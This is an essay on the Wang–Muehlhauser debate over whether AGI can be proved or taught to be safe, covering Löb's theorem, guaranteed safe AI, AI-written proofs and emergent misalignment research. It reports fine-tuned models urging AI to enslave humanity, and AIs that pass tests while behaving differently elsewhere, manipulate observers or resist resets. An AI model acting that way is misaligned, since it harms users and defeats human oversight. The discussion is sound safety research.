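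The 2010 paper ruled out guarantees about outcomes. Its example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Someone inspecting the program could not be sure that it would win, but might see that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Wang's point about theorems therefore addressed a claim that Muehlhauser's institute had already rejected. His objection about changing goals was more relevant, because it challenged the kind of proof that Yudkowsky wanted.

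### How far Muehlhauser came to agree

In October 2013 Muehlhauser accepted much of Wang's conclusion. He wrote in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) that nobody could ever build an AGI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because the formal definition of friendliness might leave out something people care about and the proof might contain a mistake.

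He took his examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out a much easier attack that the proof did not cover, which was to trick a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" type of digital signature, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it. One of the original proofs, only four pages long, contained an error that nobody had noticed.

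Muehlhauser thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. This is close to Wang's question about where the specifications would come from. But Muehlhauser didn't mention Wang, and neither changing goals nor ignorance was part of his argument.

Muehlhauser also explained that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people so often misunderstood it. He had not found Yudkowsky using it, but a reader later pointed him to "provably correct Friendly AI" in a 2008 post, so Wang's reading was understandable.

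Muehlhauser still believed that proofs offered more precision than any other method and were a useful complement to testing. He summed up MIRI's message more strongly, saying that an AI proved correct might work but an unproved one "definitely won't work". Nothing in the post supports the claim about unproved AIs, since his examples show only that proofs can fail.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

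Goal stability turned out to be hard to prove even in theory. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a MIRI paper on "tiling agents", which build successors with the same goals, and those successors do the same, like identical tiles covering a floor.

An agent might be designed to act only when it can prove, from certain axioms, that the action is safe. Before building a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it would have to prove that building it is safe. The agent can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it needs to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Since the two share their axioms, the agent has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion.

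A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to proving an AI friendly. If a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that a disastrous action is safe. So an agent with consistent axioms can't prove that everything a successor with the same axioms proves is true. It can do this for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a successor with still weaker axioms, and each generation could prove less than the last.

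Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial ways around the problem. In 2016 other MIRI researchers described "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. A reasoner using it comes to trust its own future beliefs, but the method needs far too much computing power to be practical. Replacing certainty with probability moved MIRI's work a little closer to NARS, where no belief reaches full confidence.

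### Goertzel's middle position

Goertzel, who had debated Muehlhauser in the same interview series, proposed a compromise in a 2024 paper on "metagoals", which are goals about how a system's other goals may change. Some are meant to keep those goals stable while leaving the system free to modify itself in other ways. Others let those goals evolve but control the pace. Goertzel recommended combining the two kinds and adjusting the balance to the situation.

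His mathematics relies on fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a process leaves some state unchanged. For example, suppose each rewrite halves the difference between any two sets of goals. After ten rewrites, the difference between two systems' goals would be 1/1,024 of what it was at the start. Both systems would be approaching a single set of goals that further rewriting would not change.

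Goertzel's proposal combines Wang's view that goals will change with Muehlhauser's view that designers should not leave the changes to chance. But a metagoal is also a goal, and Wang's argument gives no reason to exempt it from drift. A real system's rewrites depend on what the system experiences, so whether they meet the theorem's conditions is partly an empirical question. Even if the system settled on stable goals, those goals could be bad.

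### Guaranteed safe AI

A goal-stability proof needs a precise statement of the system's goals, and today's leading AI systems don't contain one. They are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from goals a programmer wrote into the code. MIRI had anticipated this difficulty. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said that the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", very different from a system designed for safety from the beginning.

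More recent proposals call for proof that an AI cannot do certain harmful things, whatever its goals. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They wanted safeguards, both in the AGI and in the infrastructure around it, that would hold even if the AGI were hostile. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both.

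This avoids Wang's objection about changing goals, because a barrier that can contain a hostile AI can also contain one whose goals have drifted. His other objections still apply, since people have to agree on the specification and the model of the world may be wrong or incomplete. For example, to prove that a DNA-printing machine will never make a dangerous virus, somebody first has to define mathematically which sequences are dangerous, which depends on human biology that nobody fully understands.

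Some harms are hard even to define. A commenter on the 2024 post *Provably Safe AI*, which set out the advocates' programme, asked whether people would still have their "property rights" if an AI persuaded them with an extremely convincing but wrong argument. The commenter had worked on provable security in cryptography and, like Muehlhauser, worried that a proof of safety would later turn out to be wrong.

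Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work along these lines since 2024. Dalrymple, who founded the programme, set out its ambition in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. He believed that people would eventually be able to build checkable mathematical models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. An outcome proof would need roughly that description of the world.

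The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems had improved so quickly that building better tools for them made more sense than training specialised systems. In May 2026, his successor, Nora Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* moving £18 million into mathematical tools and concentrating first on cybersecurity. She also thought it less likely that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

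The guarantees Ammann describes include upper limits on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. Such a limit is more modest than a promise of safety, but it is still only as reliable as the model it is based on. She also wants research on how to choose acceptable levels of risk in a way that the people affected would consider legitimate. Wang had raised the same problem when he asked where the specifications would come from.

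Checking an AI's actions one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of AI agents built on language models, describes an experiment in which a verifier blocked most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. Two other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The survey also found that when software translates ordinary instructions into formal specifications, those specifications usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A verifier could then correctly prove that an agent obeys a rule nobody intended.

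### What proof can do in 2026

Code proofs have become much easier to produce. They used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

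The project started from existing tests that feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 megabytes is more than 150 million digits long, so testing could never cover them all, but the proofs do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 test programs. They show that each program exits normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks. The proofs assume that the real computer behaves like the researchers' mathematical model of the chip and operating system.

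These proofs show only that code meets a narrow specification. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank square could pass if it never crashed. The proofs don't cover Claude's own goals or whether people will use the libraries well. The libraries are the kind of software Wang had in mind on 12 April 2012, when he wrote that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee safety but would make the system an ordinary, unintelligent computer.

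The project does support one of the main hopes behind guaranteed safe AI, that people can use an AI's work without trusting the AI. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described how a person would write the specification, an AI would write both the program and the proof, and a small, simple program would check the proof. A sound checker would reject a faulty proof even if the AI were mistaken or hostile.

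The person then has to get the specification right. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude translate a program into formal logic and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but say it did not establish that the program was correct. They write that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

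## Can an AI be made safe by education, and must it be built first?

Wang expected safety to come mainly from education, by which he meant controlling a system's early experience to shape its goals, beliefs and actions. He also thought nobody could learn how to educate an AGI without having one to teach. If he was right on both points, Muehlhauser's plan to put safety first could not work.

### Wang's plan for educating a machine

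In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang divides the life of a NARS system into five stages:

1. Core: programmers write the system's reasoning rules and control mechanism. These never change, and apart from a few settings they are the same in every NARS system.
2. Operations: developers connect the core to sensors, motors or software tools, which determine how the system can affect its surroundings.
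3. Initial memory: the system starts with an empty memory or with some goals and beliefs already loaded. Later experience can revise them.
4. Education: a human or machine tutor controls what the system experiences, or developers feed it chosen material.
5. Exploration: once the system is mature enough, its developers release it to learn on its own from unrestricted experience.

Education and exploration can overlap. Developers can also skip education by copying an educated system's memory into a new one. Wang doubts that loading a long list of facts and goals would achieve the same result, because a student organises its lessons and learns much that was never stated in them.

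Wang calls the core morally neutral because the same reasoning rules work with any goals and beliefs. If two systems with identical cores were brought up differently, one could turn out helpful and the other harmful. He would load some initial goals in the spirit of the laws the novelist Isaac Asimov invented to keep fictional robots from harming people. But these goals might lose influence as the system developed new ones, so its safety would depend mostly on teaching.

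Wang's own scheme leaves more room for safe design than this suggests, because the operations a system can perform usually stay the same throughout its life. If a designer gives a system no means of sending messages or moving money, a bad education cannot easily undo that safety decision.

Wang claims that nobody can fully control a system's experience. This is convincing for any system in general use, because it will meet situations its teachers never imagined. He adds that if people could fully control a system's experience, its behaviour would be fully predictable and it could not be fully intelligent.

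That second claim is doubtful. If developers recorded everything a NARS system experienced, including its random choices, and replayed it to an identical copy, they could predict everything the copy did, yet it would be reasoning exactly as the original had. Wang, Liu and Dougherty similarly write in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018) that NARS's decisions would look predetermined to an all-knowing observer but would still be the system's own. Full control would therefore make a system less useful, but not necessarily less intelligent. Teachers could keep tight control during education and relax it gradually.

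### How far does the comparison with children go?

Wang told Muehlhauser that nobody could design a "safe AI", just as nobody could require parents to have only babies who would never become criminals. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post dismissed the comparison as a surface analogy. Another took it seriously and found it alarming, because people are terrible at educating children and an AI would lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most adults predictable.

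One reader replied that children on average grow up to be average people, and that an AI as good as the average person would be good enough. Another asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The same question applies to Wang's comparison. Police, courts and other people of similar strength help restrain a badly raised child, so society doesn't rely on education alone. An AI much more powerful than the people around it would escape most of those controls.

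Wang, Liu and Dougherty gave a partial answer, which also addressed Muehlhauser's earlier question about whether humans were near a natural ceiling. They defined intelligence as *S*′(*t*), the rate at which a system's total problem-solving ability, *S*(*t*), grows over time. They suspected that intelligence in this sense has a ceiling not much above the human level, and they doubted that anyone could build a system in which both *S*(*t*) and *S*′(*t*) grew exponentially.

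The ceiling offers little protection, because the harm a system could do depends on its current abilities as well as on how fast it learns. Wang and his co-authors expect AGI's *S*(*t*) to grow without limit even if *S*′(*t*) stays constant. They also note that machines, unlike people, can start with very different abilities. A machine that learned no faster than a person, but started with a copy of an educated predecessor's memory, could on its first day be far more capable than any child.

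Developers would have advantages that parents lack. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that developers could monitor an AI's thoughts, copy the designs that worked and raise the AI in a controlled virtual world. They could also give two identical systems different lessons and compare the results. Wang similarly writes in his book that nature and nurture are easier to separate in artificial systems than in people or animals.

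These are large advantages, but they depend on tests revealing what a system has learned. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposed safety methods, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) warned that an AI rewarded for good behaviour might behave well in tests and very differently elsewhere. It might not share the concepts behind a rule. For example, someone might teach it that painlessly killing a person who will die within a microsecond anyway is acceptable if some good comes of it. If the AI then redefined a second as a thousand years, people would be horrified, but nobody would have thought to forbid it. If tests missed a fault like this, every copy of the system would have it.

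Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that people have to observe a virtual world to learn anything from it, which gives an AI that understands people a chance to manipulate them. They added that a superhuman AI might find ways to prevent a reset. They considered confinement a useful first line of defence against less advanced systems, but did not think it safe to rely on.

They were sceptical of teaching by reward alone. Their main long-term hope was for an AI that learns and extrapolates human values, as Muehlhauser also recommended. An AI that learned morality by being similar to humans seemed to them possibly easier to build but less reliable, since humans have a long record of abusing power. They also pointed out in their survey that, with any kind of moral education, the AI has to behave safely before it has finished learning. During that time it could do far more damage than a young child who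 has not yet learned right from wrong.

### Should safety research come before capability research?

Wang rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to speed up safety research and slow down capability research, writing that higher safety could come only from "more research on all related topics".

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Muehlhauser asked Wang whether, on the principle that more research brings more safety, people should vigorously research how to make the virus even deadlier to humans. He said he was only trying to understand Wang's principle, not broadly comparing AGI with a supervirus.

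Without discussing the virus, Wang answered that nobody had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down for safety's sake, though Muehlhauser was welcome to promote his own research and attract people to it. Muehlhauser replied the same day that almost all the resources for AGI research were going to capabilities.

One reader defended Wang by arguing that scientists knew enough about flu to tell which experiments were dangerous, whereas AGI research was more like virology in 1892, when Dmitri Ivanovsky was doing some of the first work on viruses. The reader said it would have been absurd to tell Ivanovsky to stop until he could show that his research was safe. But Ivanovsky was studying a disease that already existed, and AGI researchers are trying to create something new. Another reader argued that people would probably use an AGI soon after learning how to build it, so methods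 for making it safe had to be ready by then.

The bird flu question shows that Wang's principle needs exceptions, but not that AGI is one of them, and Wang could fairly say that delay has drawbacks too. His demand for evidence is harder to defend. He believed that only actual AI research could reveal what kind of AGI was possible, so the most relevant evidence might not arrive until somebody had built a dangerous system. People sometimes have to decide on precautions before then. Flu researchers, including Fouchier, had agreed in January 2012 to pause the most controversial experiments, and the pause lasted a year.

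Wang argued for building first because he thought a theory of education could not be proved in advance. Researchers would learn most of it from "baby AGIs", much as many parents learn by raising children. Muehlhauser replied with a list of open problems, most of which he thought people could work on without knowing how to build an AGI. One was finding out what humans want, which required work in philosophy and research on how an AI could learn people's preferences.

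Later research partly supports both men. MIRI's work on Löb's theorem needed no AGI, but it concerned agents that rely on formal proofs, not neural networks. Work on learning human preferences proved more useful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later used this basic method to train ChatGPT. The researchers needed working systems to experiment on, as Wang expected, but those systems were far from AGI.

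Wang's doubts about guarantees also support Muehlhauser's case. The reader who worried about badly raised children noticed that Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research, that it might be impossible, but no reason to continue capability research. If education is the best method available, might fail, and can't be studied properly until the first AGI exists, then building that AGI is a gamble, which is a reason to approach it slowly.

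Wang could reply that the first AGIs would be as weak as babies, so their teachers could safely learn from mistakes. That would be a good answer if abilities grew slowly and lessons from weak systems still worked on strong ones. He did not argue for either condition in his letters. His own theory casts doubt on slow growth, because if developers can copy one system's memory into the next, only the first has to be taught from the beginning.

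### Is training a language model a form of education?

Developers now try to teach AI systems principles as well as skills. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a written "constitution", and the version published in January 2026 explains the reasons for its principles. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). These are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

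This is close to Wang's idea of shaping a system with carefully chosen material. But his book distinguishes education from repeatedly giving a system examples of the desired inputs and outputs until it settles on a function that fits them. His lecture notes for Temple University's *CIS 5603. Artificial Intelligence* classify the first phase of language-model training as self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, when a model predicts the next word of a text, the correct answer is the word that actually follows. By Wang's distinction, this training fits a function to examples and does not count as education.

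In *Different Conceptions of Learning*, Wang and Li explain that NARS is supposed to learn as it works, and that it never settles into a fixed relation between input and output. They call this kind of learning more general and flexible but "less predictable". That is a disadvantage for safety, because a NARS system would keep changing after it had passed its tests, whereas a company can test a finished language model and then release the same model.

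Wang has been sceptical of language models. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he argued in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* that such models imitate how people use language. He acknowledged that human trainers then reward or punish the models' answers, but he thought the models had no opinions of their own. He wrote that when somebody reports that "ChatGPT thinks" something, this really means that people think it.

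Two years later, Wang (2025) returned to the subject in *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*. He said that models could solve many reasoning problems without a reasoning mechanism in the traditional sense. He argued that a model taught a rule of logic learns it as another belief about what follows from what, whereas NARS has its rules built in. He also asked which goals AI "agents" were supposed to be pursuing. Wang would therefore probably not consider training on a constitution to be education in his full sense. Such training can still be effective, and experiments have shown that training can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the lessons.

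### When a narrow lesson has broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they called "emergent misalignment". A model is misaligned when its behavior conflicts with what its developers or users intend. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

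*Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with none before the training. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice. The effect also appeared in other leading models, including one from Alibaba, and it remains unclear how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another (Nature Asia, 2026).

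In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another model on similar insecure code, but the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The apparent reason for an action seems to have mattered as well as the action itself. This lends some support to OpenAI's hope of teaching models why principles matter, and it fits Wang's view that a student does more than record its lessons.

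The answers are harder to reconcile with Wang's claim that a model's opinions are just what people think, since few people want AI to enslave them. He could say that the extra training taught the model to imitate a nastier sort of person. Even then, a small set of lessons that never mentioned enslaving anyone would have changed which sort of person it imitated.

Other training material has produced the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then tried to reverse the effect by adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, using two versions of the method.

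| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Score on an honesty test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the financial training | 0% | 56.3% |
| After the financial training | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| After the first adjustment | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| After the second adjustment | 20.8% | 74.6% |

This change, more direct than any a parent could make to a child's mind, roughly halved the misalignment. But the model still gave misaligned answers at least a fifth of the time. It also scored higher for honesty than it had originally, so developers who tested only its honesty would have thought they had fixed it.

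The damage may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training had broad but uneven effects. Measuring a model's internal activity in response to a question before the training helped predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, hoping the model could learn the narrow task equally well with less damage to its general behaviour, but found no strong examples of this.

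These experiments support Wang's view that people have to work with real systems to learn how to educate an AI. They also illustrate Muehlhauser's worry about the order of research, because GPT-4o was already a public product when Betley and colleagues discovered the effect.

### What has happened to the order of research?

Companies now study safety and capability at the same time, and some evidence of how well this was working emerged in 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the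 company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This supports Muehlhauser's position. If models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, then making them more capable removes the main protection. Better education would have to replace it, and METR was not convinced that it had done so yet.

More capable AI can also help with safety research, as Wang might have hoped. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten known, measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Slowing capability research too early would have delayed this help. But the study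 doesn't show that the agents could find an unknown fault in a model as capable as themselves.

Anthropic has since tried a small version of what Muehlhauser proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued.

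The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The delay may help Anthropic make its own model safer, but it gives everyone else very little extra time. Slowing the whole field would require other developers to join in, and Muehlhauser's letters to Wang did not explain how to persuade them. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation, but they warned that AGI's economic and military value, and the difficulty of checking whether countries kept to an agreement, could lead to an unstoppable arms race.
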